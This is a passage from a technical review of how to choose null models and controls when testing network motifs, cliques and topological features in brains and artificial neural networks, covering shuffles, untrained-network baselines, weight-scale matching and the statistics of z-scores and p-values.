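Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently reached the same conclusion. They also drew masks at random, using a simple formula that keeps a smaller share of connections in deeper layers. With 98% of its weights removed this way, a ResNet-32 classifier reached 89.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set, compared with 87.9% to 89.2% for three established pruning methods.

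The exact placement of connections matters more when they are chosen using a partly or fully trained network. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, choose all the connections jointly instead of scoring each one separately. Their masks pass the checks that SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow fail, including shuffling within layers. With 1.44% of the weights left in a ResNet-20, their method reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for SynFlow.

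| Mask | Weights when training resumes | Effect of shuffling the mask within layers |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or largest weights, chosen before training (Frankle and colleagues) | Initial | Accuracy the same or higher |
| Largest weights after training (Su and colleagues) | Reset to initial | Accuracy the same |
| Largest weights after training (Frankle and colleagues) | Trained | Accuracy lower |
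| SNIP, SynFlow or largest weights, chosen during training (Frankle and colleagues) | Partly trained | Larger losses as accuracy improves with later pruning |
| Concrete Ticket Search (Arora and Teuscher) | After 7.5 epochs | Fails to preserve accuracy |

Placement can matter even without training. In Arora and Teuscher's comparison, a method called Gem-Miner also passes the checks, although it searches for its mask in a network with random initial weights.

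Shuffling a mask can lower accuracy even if the wiring doesn't matter, because the network also loses useful weights. When a mask keeps the largest trained weights, the shuffled mask keeps a random selection of the trained weights, most of which are small. Su and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the mask fixed and shuffling only the surviving weights. In a trained ResNet-32 with 95% of its weights removed, this lowered accuracy after retraining from 93.0% to 91.3%. Resetting the surviving weights to their initial values gave 91.4%. Much of the benefit of the trained network therefore came from its weights rather than the mask.

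The result for masks chosen before training is the most informative for motif studies. If shuffling leaves accuracy unchanged, a motif more common in the original mask than in the shuffled ones cannot be necessary for that accuracy. If accuracy falls, the loss of the motif is only one possible reason. Edge swaps that preserve every unit's degree would show whether changes in degree alone explain the drop.

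### How correlation makes triangles

Many studies build the graph from activity instead of weights, and connect two units if their activations correlate across a set of inputs. Such graphs contain many triangles for a purely mathematical reason. If A correlates with B and B with C, then

r(A,C) ≥ r(A,B) · r(B,C) − √((1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)).

If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees, so A and C can be at most about 74 degrees apart. The cosine of 74 degrees is about 0.28.

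At a threshold of 0.25, the three units would therefore have to form a triangle. At 0.5, a triangle is likely but not certain. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is above 0.5.

A shared input can produce much larger cliques. Suppose ten units each have a correlation of 0.8 with the same signal, and their noise is independent. Every pair of units then has a correlation of 0.64, so at a threshold of 0.5 the graph is a single clique of ten units with 120 triangles.

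Shuffling the entries of the correlation matrix can produce combinations that no set of activations could, such as correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 among three units. The random graphs therefore have too few triangles, and almost any real activity will show an excess of triangles by comparison.

Shuffling activations avoids impossible correlation matrices. It permutes each unit's activations separately across the inputs, which preserves the unit's values but breaks their relationship to other units' activations. With 10,000 inputs, the correlations left by chance are typically around 0.01. At a threshold of 0.5 the random graph would be empty, so researchers have to compare graphs with the same number of connections. Even then, the test can show only that the units are not independent, which a single strong correlation would already show.

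### Shuffled and geometric controls for place cells

In *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) compared neural activity with a more demanding control. They recorded place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. For 88 cells, they measured how often each pair fired within a second of each other. (This is not the usual correlation coefficient, so the exact bound of 0.28 does not apply.) They then added connections in order from strongest correlation to weakest and counted cavities at each density.

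They used three controls:

- Shuffled matrices contain the same correlations in random positions. In a filtration, they behave like density-matched random graphs.
- Row-sum matrices are random except that each cell's total correlation matches the real one on average. They account for cells that follow the activity of the whole population more closely than others.
- Geometric matrices come from random points in a cube of 5 to 88 dimensions, with stronger connections between closer points.

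The matrix from the real cells had about a tenth as many cavities as the shuffled matrices, a significant difference in dimensions 1, 2 and 3. The row-sum matrices closely resembled the shuffled ones, so differences in the cells' total correlations could not explain the lower count. The geometric matrices had similar numbers of cavities to the real data. In these matrices, as in brain tissue, closeness produces triangles, which soon fill any loop. Eight of nine recordings from exploring rats agreed with the geometric control.

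To test whether place coding was responsible, Giusti and colleagues simulated cells that fired only according to the rat's position. These cells reproduced the geometric result. They then scrambled each cell's preferred region into random pixels, so that all cells still depended on the rat's path but no longer had compact regions. The number of one-dimensional cavities remained compatible with geometry, but the numbers in dimensions 2 and 3 were too high for geometry, though still lower than in the shuffled matrices. A shared signal is therefore enough to produce fewer cavities than shuffling does, and only the geometric control showed that the shape of the preferred regions mattered.

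The cells also matched the geometric control in all five recordings of rats running in a wheel and in three of four recordings during REM sleep. Giusti and colleagues concluded that the geometry comes from the hippocampal circuit itself and not just from the animal's changing position.

Any recording of 88 cells is "geometric" in the sense that 88 points can be placed in 87 dimensions so that their distances have the same ranking as the cells' correlations. The test shows only that the cavity counts are typical of points scattered evenly in a cube, and other processes might produce similar counts.

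### Loops in the embeddings of a gene model

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a pattern that passed a shuffle test but failed a rewiring test. The main model was scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. It represents each gene as an embedding, a list of numbers, in each of its 12 layers. An AI system proposed and ran the experiments, which tested 141 hypotheses.

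For samples of 350 genes, the system reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions and connected genes at increasing distances. A loop's lifetime is the difference between the distance at which it appears and the larger distance at which it fills in. The system added up the lifetimes of all loops and compared the total with those from 20 feature shuffles, which permute the numbers in the embeddings. The real total was significantly higher in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for immune tissue and for a second lung dataset.

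A feature shuffle removes every correlation between the features. Real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas shuffled ones spread out more evenly. If the shuffle comes before the reduction to 20 dimensions, the shuffled points also lose more of their spread in that step and end up closer together, which shortens the lifetimes of their loops. The excess could therefore come from the overall shape and size of the point cloud, even if the genes have no special circular arrangement.

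The second control used a graph in which each gene connects to its nearest neighbours, typically 12. Degree-preserving rewiring kept each gene's number of neighbours but changed which genes they were. None of the 24 layer tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but depend on which genes are neighbours, rather than being a deeper geometric property.

But rewiring removes all information about distance, which makes the test very hard to pass. If 350 genes have exactly 12 neighbours each, the graph has 2,100 connections and 2,100 − 350 + 1 = 1,751 independent loops. A rewired graph has only about 222 triangles to fill them, so at least 1,529 stay open. If the genes form a perfect circle, each connected to the six nearest on either side, triangles fill every loop except the circle itself. Even this clearest possible loop would fail the test, because the original graph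 has one open loop and the rewired graph has more than 1,500.

Measuring lifetimes on the rewired graph would change the numbers but would not remove the bias. The same effect gave the worm far fewer one-dimensional cavities than its density-matched graph. The failure in 24 tests is therefore weak evidence against the loops, just as the success against the feature shuffle is weak evidence for them.

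A fairer control would roughly preserve the distances. For example, random points could be drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real embeddings, which keeps the size and stretch of the cloud but has no built-in loops. Comparing the longest lifetime instead of the total would also help, because one large circle would then count for more than hundreds of small gaps.

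## Untrained networks as controls

An untrained control has random initial weights and so removes learning, whereas a weight shuffle keeps the values that the network has learned. The architecture, inputs and measuring procedure stay the same, so they are enough to explain any pattern that is equally common in the trained and untrained networks.

A network can produce seemingly meaningful results without any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish seemed to show responses to human emotions. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. It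 is harder to rule out effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

Random layers can produce such effects because they still pass on information about their input. Units that respond to the same feature of the input can therefore form triangles in a correlation graph before training.

### Comparisons that answer other questions

Researchers sometimes train several networks from different random seeds and find the same pattern in all of them, as with the 350 pruned flight-control networks. This shows that the result is repeatable, but untrained networks may be just as consistent with one another. For example, untrained versions of a fully connected layered network all have the same number of cavities.

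Training on random labels is another control. The network receives the usual inputs, but the labels have nothing to do with them, so it can only memorise the labels. Its weights still grow and adapt to the inputs. Comparing it with a normally trained network can show which patterns depend on the real relation between inputs and labels. A pattern that appears in both networks may still be a product of training.

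If a pattern survives a shuffle of the trained weights but is absent from the untrained network, training may have produced it by changing the sizes of the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists intermediate controls, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained network.

### Matching the scale of the weights

Training often makes weights larger, and this alone can change a motif count. Suppose the weights of an untrained layer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and researchers keep every connection whose weight is above 0.2 or below −0.2. About 4.6% of the connections remain. If training did nothing but multiply every weight by 1.3, 12.4% would remain. A bi-fan needs four connections, so the expected number of bi-fans would rise about 55-fold, even though the weights are still in random positions.

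Keeping a fixed share of the strongest connections in each layer solves this problem for graphs of weights, but not always for graphs of activity. In a transformer, a function called softmax turns attention scores into shares that add up to 100%. Scores of 0.1 and 0 give shares of 52% and 48%, but scores of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12%. Larger weights can therefore concentrate attention on a few words without any learned preference for those words.

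In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a control that matches the scale of the trained weights. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They also tested the models' actual initial weights, which are public. They used these controls to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, but the same control would work for graphs.

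On several measures, the models with redrawn weights were closer to the trained models than the models with initial weights were. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the initial weights differ in size from the trained ones. Comparing trained models only with models that have initial weights can therefore exaggerate how much of the difference comes from learned structure.

Redrawing the weights preserves the mean and variance of each matrix, but not an unusual number of very large weights, which are the ones a high threshold selects. Shuffling the weights preserves these large values exactly. If a pattern in the trained network differs from that in the initial network but not from that in the redrawn or shuffled network, the most likely explanation is weight scale.

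### Motifs before and after training

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, an early study of motifs in artificial networks, Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020) analysed small classifiers before and after training. They used two artificial datasets, one with a tree-like structure and one with separate clusters. The main network had layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units. At both stages, they removed weights close to zero, counted motifs of four and five units, and calculated z-scores against randomised versions of the network.

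They also compared three ways of setting the initial weights. The Normal scheme draws them from the same narrow bell curve in every layer. The Orthogonal scheme constrains each weight matrix so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. The Glorot scheme uses a bell curve whose variance depends on the sizes of the two layers it connects.

The choice of initialization scheme strongly affected the results. With Normal weights, the four-unit motifs started with fairly flat z-scores and changed the most during training. With Orthogonal and Glorot weights, the z-scores were already pronounced before training. In an earlier version under the same title, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) noted that the two most over-represented motifs already ranked highest in these networks before training.

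Weight size followed a similar pattern. Among the weights left after small ones were removed, the average size grew by 37% and 23% on the two datasets under the Normal scheme, but by only 4% to 9% under the other two schemes. Even after training, the Normal weights were smaller on average than the initial weights of the other schemes. The motif changes could therefore partly reflect weight scale, although the cutoff for removing small weights adapted to the overall spread of the weights.

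Differences between layers may have mattered more. Under the Glorot scheme, the variance of a weight is inversely proportional to the combined size of the two layers it connects, so the last layer's weights are typically almost twice as large as the first's. A single cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations for the whole network would keep about 9% of the connections in the first layer and 37% in the last. Under the Normal scheme, it would keep about 13% in every layer. The two untrained networks would then have different motif counts even though their weights are equally random.

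The untrained networks can also be used to check the null model. A network with independent random weights is already a random layered network. If the randomised versions had preserved its layers and the number of connections between them, its z-scores should have been close to zero. The pronounced z-scores under the Glorot scheme suggest that the randomised versions did not preserve this structure.

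Zambra and colleagues suggested that Orthogonal and Glorot networks learned faster because useful motifs were present from the start. But these networks also began with larger weights, which alone can speed up learning. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell how much the final motifs were due to learning and how much to the initial weights. They also said the layered design might have favoured certain motifs from the beginning.

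### Directed simplices in quadrant classifiers

Bleher provides the most direct comparison of directed simplices in trained and untrained networks. The networks classify points in a square by quadrant. They have two inputs, two hidden layers and four outputs. One architecture has four units in each hidden layer, and the other has three in the first and four in the second. The complexes include only the hidden units, so they have eight vertices in the first architecture and seven in the second.

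The construction works as follows:

1. Choose 128 points that the network clearly assigns to one quadrant.
2. Choose a hidden unit and move each point so that the unit's activation falls to zero. The weights stay the same.
3. Test whether this changes the activation of another unit by more than a small margin across the 128 points. If it does, add a connection from the first unit to the second.
4. To find larger simplices, suppress all the units of an existing simplex together and test a further unit. Add the new simplex only if the effect is significant and all its smaller faces are already present.
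5. Continue until no candidate passes.

This procedure can produce large simplices even though the networks have no skip connections. Suppressing a second-layer unit moves the point, which also changes first-layer units, so connections can run backward or within a layer.

Bleher built three kinds of network for each architecture. The handcrafted networks have weights chosen by hand, so every step of the computation is known. The trained networks classify more than 99% of points correctly, and the untrained ones about 25%, which is chance. Each untrained network received the same points as the trained network of the same architecture, because selecting points by the untrained network's outputs would have picked out an arbitrary region. The table gives the total number of simplices, including single units.

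| Hidden layers | Quadrant | Handcrafted | Trained | Untrained, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 units | 1 | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 4 and 4 units | 2 | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 4 and 4 units | 3 | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 and 4 units | 4 | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |
| 3 and 4 units | 1 | 13 | 365 | 15, 10, 11 |
| 3 and 4 units | 2 | 17 | 346 | 327, 10, 11 |
| 3 and 4 units | 3 | 13 | 87 | 30, 10, 7 |
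| 3 and 4 units | 4 | 23 | 32 | 19, 23, 19 |

Bleher concludes that the size and dimension of a complex do not show that its structure was learned. The trained networks look highly organised when compared only with the handcrafted ones. Their complexes contain up to 365 simplices, against at most 23, and four of the eight reach dimension 4, while no handcrafted complex goes above dimension 2. But three of the 24 untrained complexes also reach dimension 4. In the first architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes are larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant, although all twelve are smaller in the second.

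The handcrafted complexes are small partly because of how Bleher designed the networks. In the first architecture, each handcrafted unit in the first layer responds to only one coordinate. Moving a point along that coordinate to switch off the unit leaves the units for the other coordinate unchanged, so no connection forms between them. Random weights usually make each unit respond to both coordinates, so switching off one unit tends to affect others.

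The large totals also depend on counting every ordering of the same units separately. If five units all affect one another, they form 20 connections, 60 simplices of dimension 2, 120 of dimension 3 and 120 of dimension 4, 320 in all. The trained complexes with 365 and 346 simplices each have 120 of dimension 4, so a single group of five units could account for most of each complex. The untrained complex has 327 simplices, exactly the number that one such group and the seven single units would produce. So for quadrant 2, the trained network and this untrained one may have almost the same structure.

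Even the consistent difference in the second architecture is weak evidence of learning, because the twelve untrained complexes come from only three networks. If training had no effect, the one trained network would still have a one in four chance of having the largest total. In the first architecture, the trained network's total of 414 is only the third largest, behind 584 and 490.

The trained counts are also sensitive to the statistical test. For quadrant 3 in the second architecture, dropping the correction for multiple comparisons increases the number of connections from 18 to 24 and the number of larger simplices from 62 to 196. Each missing connection rules out every larger simplex that would contain it.

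Weight scale is less of a problem here than in the motif study, because the test measures each change relative to the normal variation in the unit's activation. Multiplying all activations by the same number would not change the complex. The number of active units could matter more. A unit that is off at all 128 points cannot be suppressed, so it has no outgoing connections. This may help explain why untrained complexes for the same quadrant range from 8 to 419 simplices. A stricter control could match the number of active units.

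### What the complexes may still reveal

The order in which simplices appear might be more informative than their number. Bleher records how far a group's activation has to fall before its effect on another unit becomes detectable. In the first handcrafted network, the connections that belong to the designed computation appear before the activation has fallen by 1%, and connections to units for neighbouring quadrants appear later. This order is harder to interpret in the trained networks because the computation inside them is unknown.

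One can also compare complexes within a network. Near the border between two quadrants, a complex should resemble the complexes from those quadrants more than the complexes from the other two. Bleher measured this with the Jaccard distance, which depends on the share of simplices two complexes have in common, and averaged it over all levels of suppression. Both handcrafted networks passed the test at all four borders, and each trained network passed at three.

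If the distances were in random order, a network would pass at a given border only one time in six. This baseline is probably too low, because points near a border are also physically close to both quadrants. An untrained network might pass for this reason alone, but Bleher did not apply the test to untrained networks. An untrained network's simplices cannot be matched directly with those of a trained network, because unit 3 in one has no particular relation to unit 3 in the other. But one could run the border test on each untrained network using its own complexes. Comparing a trained network with its own initial weights would also solve the matching problem.

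Even a learned simplex would not necessarily show a group effect, because the test measures whether suppressing several units together changes another unit, but not whether the change is larger than expected from their separate effects.

### Graph measures in transformers

In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) compared trained and untrained transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. In each layer, attention determines how much each measurement draws on the others. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the information a measurement keeps, then multiplies the results to produce one weighted graph. From this graph, Biccari and colleagues calculated a profile of each measurement's average share of the total influence.

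In untrained networks, the profiles were almost uniform. Their summed absolute difference from equal shares was about 0.018, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 in trained networks. Training changed the profiles, but softmax could produce some of this change simply because the weights grew. Weight growth alone may not explain the change, because trained networks with different seeds ranked the measurements similarly, with average correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80. Larger random weights should favour different measurements each time, unless the inputs bias them towards the same ones. A control with redrawn weights would show how much of the change comes from scale.

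The same study reports that the rows of the rollout matrix become more alike with depth, so every measurement ends up depending on the others in nearly the same proportions. Half the largest difference between two rows fell from 0.17 in networks with three layers to 0.0000015 in networks with twenty. Biccari and colleagues did not measure this in untrained networks, but a simple case shows that it does not require learning. If attention is spread equally over all measurements, each layer halves the difference, which gives 1/2³ = 0.125 after three layers and 1/2²⁰, or about 0.00000095, after twenty. The trained networks converge slightly more slowly.

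Other studies follow a language model through training without a full untrained control. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measures how loops in the cloud of activations change between saved versions of a model. Most of the change occurs in the first third of training, and shuffling the order of the versions removes this concentration. This supports the claim about when the change occurs, but doesn't link it to what the model learns. The study also shows that a cloud of random points from a bell curve, matched in number of points and dimensions, has about 238 loops, so raw loop counts need a baseline.

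Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, built graphs of the attention heads in Pythia-6.9B, connecting the 25% of pairs with the most similar activity. Their small-world index multiplies two ratios, one for clustering and one for how short the paths between heads are. Each ratio compares the graph with degree-preserving randomisations, so an index of 1 means the graph is no more small-world than its randomised versions. Between training steps 4,000 and 143,000, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on one set of reasoning problems and from 0.46 to 1.19 on a harder set, while the model's predictions improved.

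The series does not include step 0, the untrained model. If the untrained model had an index near 1, training would have first lowered the index and then largely restored it. If the index started near zero, training would have raised it throughout. The initial weights are available, since Heap and colleagues used them for models of the same family. However, Huang and colleagues recorded activity while each version of the model generated its own answers, so the text changed along with the weights. For a fair comparison, the trained and untrained models would have to be given the same text.

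## Significance, effect size and the number of random networks

Researchers usually use z-scores and p-values to express how far a real network differs from random ones. Z-scores depend on the network's size as well as its wiring, and some p-values also depend on how many random networks the researchers drew.

### Why larger networks have larger z-scores

Suppose a network consists of m separate copies of a smaller one, and a program randomises each copy on its own. The observed count O, the null mean μ and the difference between them all become m times as large. The null standard deviation σ becomes only √m times as large, because high counts in some copies offset low counts in others. The z-score therefore rises by a factor of √m:

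m(O − μ) / (√m · σ) = √m · (O − μ)/σ.

In the 2002 study by Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, the worm's neural network had 125 feedforward loops, compared with 90 ± 10 in the random networks. A hundred separate worms counted together would have 12,500 loops, compared with 9,000 ± 100, which raises the z-score from 3.5 to 35. Each neuron still has the same partners, and the real count is still 1.4 times the null mean.

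Randomising all the copies together also allows connections between copies, and the z-score rises even faster. The null mean is then only about 120 feedforward loops, because in a large, sparse network it depends only on the degrees. The hundred copies would have about 100 times as many.

### What profiles and ratios hide

*Analysis of Triplet Motifs in Biological Signed Oriented Graphs* (2018) removes the effect of size by dividing each z-score by the length of the whole list of z-scores:

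SPᵢ = zᵢ / √(Σ zⱼ²).

Multiplying every z-score by √m does not change the significance profile. Zambra and colleagues did not normalize their z-scores because all the networks they compared were the same size.

Normalising also hides how large the z-scores were. Z-scores of 0.3 and −0.4 give the profile 0.6 and −0.8, and so do 30 and −40. The first pair is typical of a random network, so two networks can have similar profiles even if one of them differs from random networks only by chance.

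The ratio of the observed count to the null mean is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show the uncertainty. The ratio is 3 when a network has 3 cliques and the null mean is 1, and also when it has 3 million and the null mean is 1 million. If cliques form independently, 8% of random networks would have at least 3 cliques in the first case, and practically none would reach 3 million in the second. Readers can calculate both the z-score and the ratio if a study reports the observed count, the null mean and the null standard deviation.

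### Rank-based p-values

A rank-based p-value does not assume that the null counts follow a bell curve. If the null model is right, the real network is just one more draw from it, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the N random networks and itself. If b of the random networks have a count at least as high as the real one, then

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1).

Many programs use b/N instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this shortcut produces too many false positives. With 20 random networks, b/N is 0.05 or less whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time (2 in 21). The shortcut can also give a p-value of zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple tests. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had a real effect.

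With N random networks, the correct formula never gives a p-value below 1/(N + 1). A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 networks, and 0.001 requires at least 999. Drawing more networks lowers this minimum but does not make an ordinary result significant. In the eight-neuron example with fixed degrees, the p-value would stay near 1/13 however many networks a researcher drew.

The formula also assumes that the random networks are independent, which fails if a program saves them after too few swaps. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (Fodor, Brand and colleagues, 2020) reports four runs of a common swapping program on the gene-regulation network of *E. coli*, each with 10,000 random networks. The estimated p-value for one motif ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. Between saved networks, the program attempted only about 1.25 swaps per connection,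 so each run contained far less information than 10,000 independent networks would.

### T-tests against the controls

In *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, Egas Santander and colleagues report much smaller p-values than ranks could give. They compared reciprocal connections with 100 random networks of each kind (p below 3×10⁻¹⁵⁵) and simplex counts with 10 (p below 4×10⁻¹⁸). Both figures come from one-sample t-tests, which ask whether the mean of the null model differs from the observed value. If x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the N random networks, the size of the difference is

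t = (O − x̄)/(s/√N) = √N · z.

Generating more random networks makes the estimate of the null mean more precise, so t keeps growing even though the real network and the null model stay the same. Suppose a network's count lies half a standard deviation above the null mean. The two-sided t-test typically gives a p-value of about 0.15 with 10 random networks and less than 0.00001 with 100. The test correctly detects that the count differs from the null mean, but the network is not unusual, because about 31% of random networks would have a higher count.

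Working backwards from the reported p-values gives the smallest gap between the real network and the null mean that could have produced them.

| | Reciprocal connections | Directed simplices |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks of each kind | 100 | 10 |
| Reported p-value | Below 3×10⁻¹⁵⁵ | Below 4×10⁻¹⁸ |
| Smallest gap, in null standard deviations | 35 | 65 |
| Lowest possible rank-based p-value | 0.0099 | 0.091 |

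The simplex counts have the weaker p-value but the larger minimum gap. With only ten random networks, a rank-based test of a single count could not reach 0.05, so the evidence for excess simplices comes from the size of the gap. Whatever the shape of the null distribution, at most about one value in 4,200 can lie 65 or more standard deviations above the mean. But ten networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the null counts are normally distributed, the true gap behind an estimate of 65 could be anywhere from about 36 to 94 standard deviations.

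A gap of many standard deviations can be small in practice. If a null model produces 100,000 reciprocal pairs on average and the pairs form independently, 35 standard deviations is a difference of 11%. Egas Santander and colleagues give the bound of 3×10⁻¹⁵⁵ for all their comparisons of reciprocal connections. Taken literally, that includes the comparison of the rat model with its distance-dependent control, in which the rat model had no excess of reciprocal connections.

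### Rare, large cliques

The normal distribution approximates counts of large cliques particularly poorly, because most random networks contain none and a few contain many. Suppose one random network in 1,000 has a group of five neurons with reciprocal connections between every pair, and the others have no simplices of dimension 4. The group forms 120 such simplices, so the mean count across random networks is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 3.8. A real network with one such group has a z-score of 32 but a p-value of 0.001, which is far larger than a normal distribution would give for that z-score. A researcher who draws 100 random networks has a 90% chance of finding none of these groups. The estimated standard deviation is then zero and the z-score is undefined.

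Fodor and colleagues discuss a study of fruit-fly proteins that reports z-scores of up to 2,011.9. On a normal distribution, a z-score that high would mean a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹, but they calculate that no motif in that network can have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸. This limit exists because the real network is one of the finitely many networks that the null model allows.

### Testing many motifs

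A pattern is usually called a motif if its p-value is below 0.01, according to *Characterization of complex networks*. There are 9,576 connected motifs of three to five neurons, so at that threshold about 96 would appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With this correction applied to a threshold of 0.05 for all these motifs, a rank-based test needs nearly 200,000 random networks. The study of excitatory and inhibitory motifs in the worm had 710 possible motifs and 1,000 shuffled networks, too few for rank-based p-values to pass the correction.

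Many motif counts depend on one another, such as those of triangles and open paths when the degrees are fixed. In the *E. coli* network, Fodor and colleagues found two motifs whose counts had a correlation of −0.999 across the random networks. The Bonferroni correction still limits false positives when counts are related, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Related counts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent counts. A clique of seven neurons contains 35 cliques of three, 35 of four, 21 of five and 7 of six, so an excess at every size may come from the same few groups of neurons.

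Researchers can use the random networks to account for both problems. For each random network, they calculate the z-scores of all the motifs and record only the highest. A motif in the real network is significant if its z-score is higher than nearly all of these maxima. This takes far fewer networks than the Bonferroni correction because each network provides one maximum for the whole set of motifs. The maxima also reflect any relationships between the motifs.

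Choosing a threshold after seeing the data makes false positives more likely. Researchers might count only connections with at least three synapses, then try five and ten, and report the threshold with the strongest result. If ten thresholds gave independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%, even if the null model were true. To correct for this, researchers can try all the thresholds on every random network too, and compare the strongest result from the real network with the strongest from each random network. Otherwise, they need to fix the threshold in advance or choose it on one dataset and test it on another.

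Whether a motif is over-represented can also depend on the statistic used. Some programs report a motif's concentration, its share of all connected groups of the same size, instead of its count. Fodor and colleagues built a network in which one pattern can be over-represented by count only if it is under-represented by concentration, and vice versa.

Even with suitable corrections, a test may identify too many patterns to be useful. In *Graph animals, subgraph sampling and motif search in large networks*, Baskerville, Grassberger and Paczuski studied protein networks from *E. coli* and yeast. Most of the connected patterns had z-scores above 10 or below −10 when compared with degree-preserving randomisations. They concluded that this null model was too different from the real networks to be of much value.

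### Choosing motifs by compression

In *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024) choose the null model and the motifs together by searching for the shortest description from which the entire network can be reconstructed.

One way to describe a real network is to list the properties that a null model fixes, then specify which network with those properties it is. Picking one of W equally likely networks takes log₂W bits. In the eight-neuron example, fixing only the number of connections leaves 1,184,040 possible networks, so the second step takes 20.2 bits. Fixing the degrees leaves 13 networks, which reduces that step to 3.7 bits, but listing eight degrees between 0 and 3 takes another 16. The two descriptions are about equally long, apart from a few bits for the size of the network. A stricter null model is therefore worthwhile only if it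 saves more bits in the second step than are needed to list its extra properties.

Motifs have to save bits in the same way:

1. Start with one of four base models, which fix either the density or the degrees, with or without reciprocal connections.
2. Sample groups of three to five neurons and find the one that saves the most bits when a single node replaces it. The description must still record the motif, the position of each neuron and the group's connections to the rest of the network.
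3. Replace that group and repeat with groups that do not overlap earlier ones. Keep the shortest description found along the way.
4. Run the program 100 times for each base model, and compare the results with the base models without motifs.

If a fixed null model generated the network, the chance that another fixed description would be at least K bits shorter than the null model's is at most 2⁻ᴷ. Saving 10 bits therefore corresponds to a p-value of at most about 0.001. Bénichou and colleagues caution that this limit may not hold for models that take the degrees from the data.

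The compression method was tested on random networks modelled on the right mushroom body of a fruit-fly larva, a learning centre with 198 neurons. It consistently identified the model that had generated the network and found no motifs. Conventional tests found many false motifs when their null model differed from the generating model, even with a Bonferroni correction.

Bénichou and colleagues then analysed 24 connectomes from worms, fruit flies, a sea squirt larva and a marine ragworm larva. The best description always fixed the degrees, usually fixed reciprocal connections too, and included motifs in 13 cases. The motifs were mostly dense, and cliques of three and five neurons were the most common. None of the eight *C. elegans* head connectomes, which range from hatching to adulthood, contained motifs by this measure.

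The number of bits saved also grows with the size of the network, so it has to be divided by the number of connections to serve as an effect size.

| Connectome | Connections | Bits saved by motifs | Bits saved per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, nervous system | 2,955 | 286 | 0.097 |
| Fly larva, both mushroom bodies | 16,956 | 5,348 | 0.32 |
| Fly larva, whole brain | 110,140 | 28,793 | 0.26 |
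| Adult fly, right antennal lobe | 36,901 | 61 | 0.0017 |

In the antennal lobe, which processes smells, the 61 bits saved by including motifs would nominally correspond to a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸, but they make up less than 0.1% of what the best description saves relative to a density-matched graph.

Bénichou and colleagues attribute the lack of motifs in some small connectomes to their structure, because network size made little difference in simulations with 100 and 300 neurons. But the left and right antennal lobes of the fly larva had motifs only when analysed together. The larger network may have made weak motifs detectable, or the motifs may partly reflect the division into left and right, which none of the base models includes.

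The base models also omit distance and cell type, so dense motifs could simply reflect local wiring. Bénichou and colleagues suggest adding groups and spatial positions to the models, which would allow direct tests of these explanations.

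## Over-strict controls and evidence of function

*Null models in network neuroscience* describes controls ranging from liberal ones, which fix few properties of a network, to conservative ones, which fix many. Researchers disagree about how many properties to fix. Some argue that a pattern explained by degrees, distances or layers needs no further explanation. Others point out that learning or natural selection may have shaped those properties, so fixing them can remove the effect under study.

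### The case for fixing known properties

Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, uses rich clubs to argue for strict controls. Many researchers had regarded rich clubs as a backbone for combining information across the brain. One rich club in the mouse belongs to the default-mode network, which in humans has a role in self-reflection and autobiographical memory. Rubinov asked whether two simpler features could produce such clubs: the total weight of each region's connections, and the total weight of connections within each module (a group of densely connected regions).

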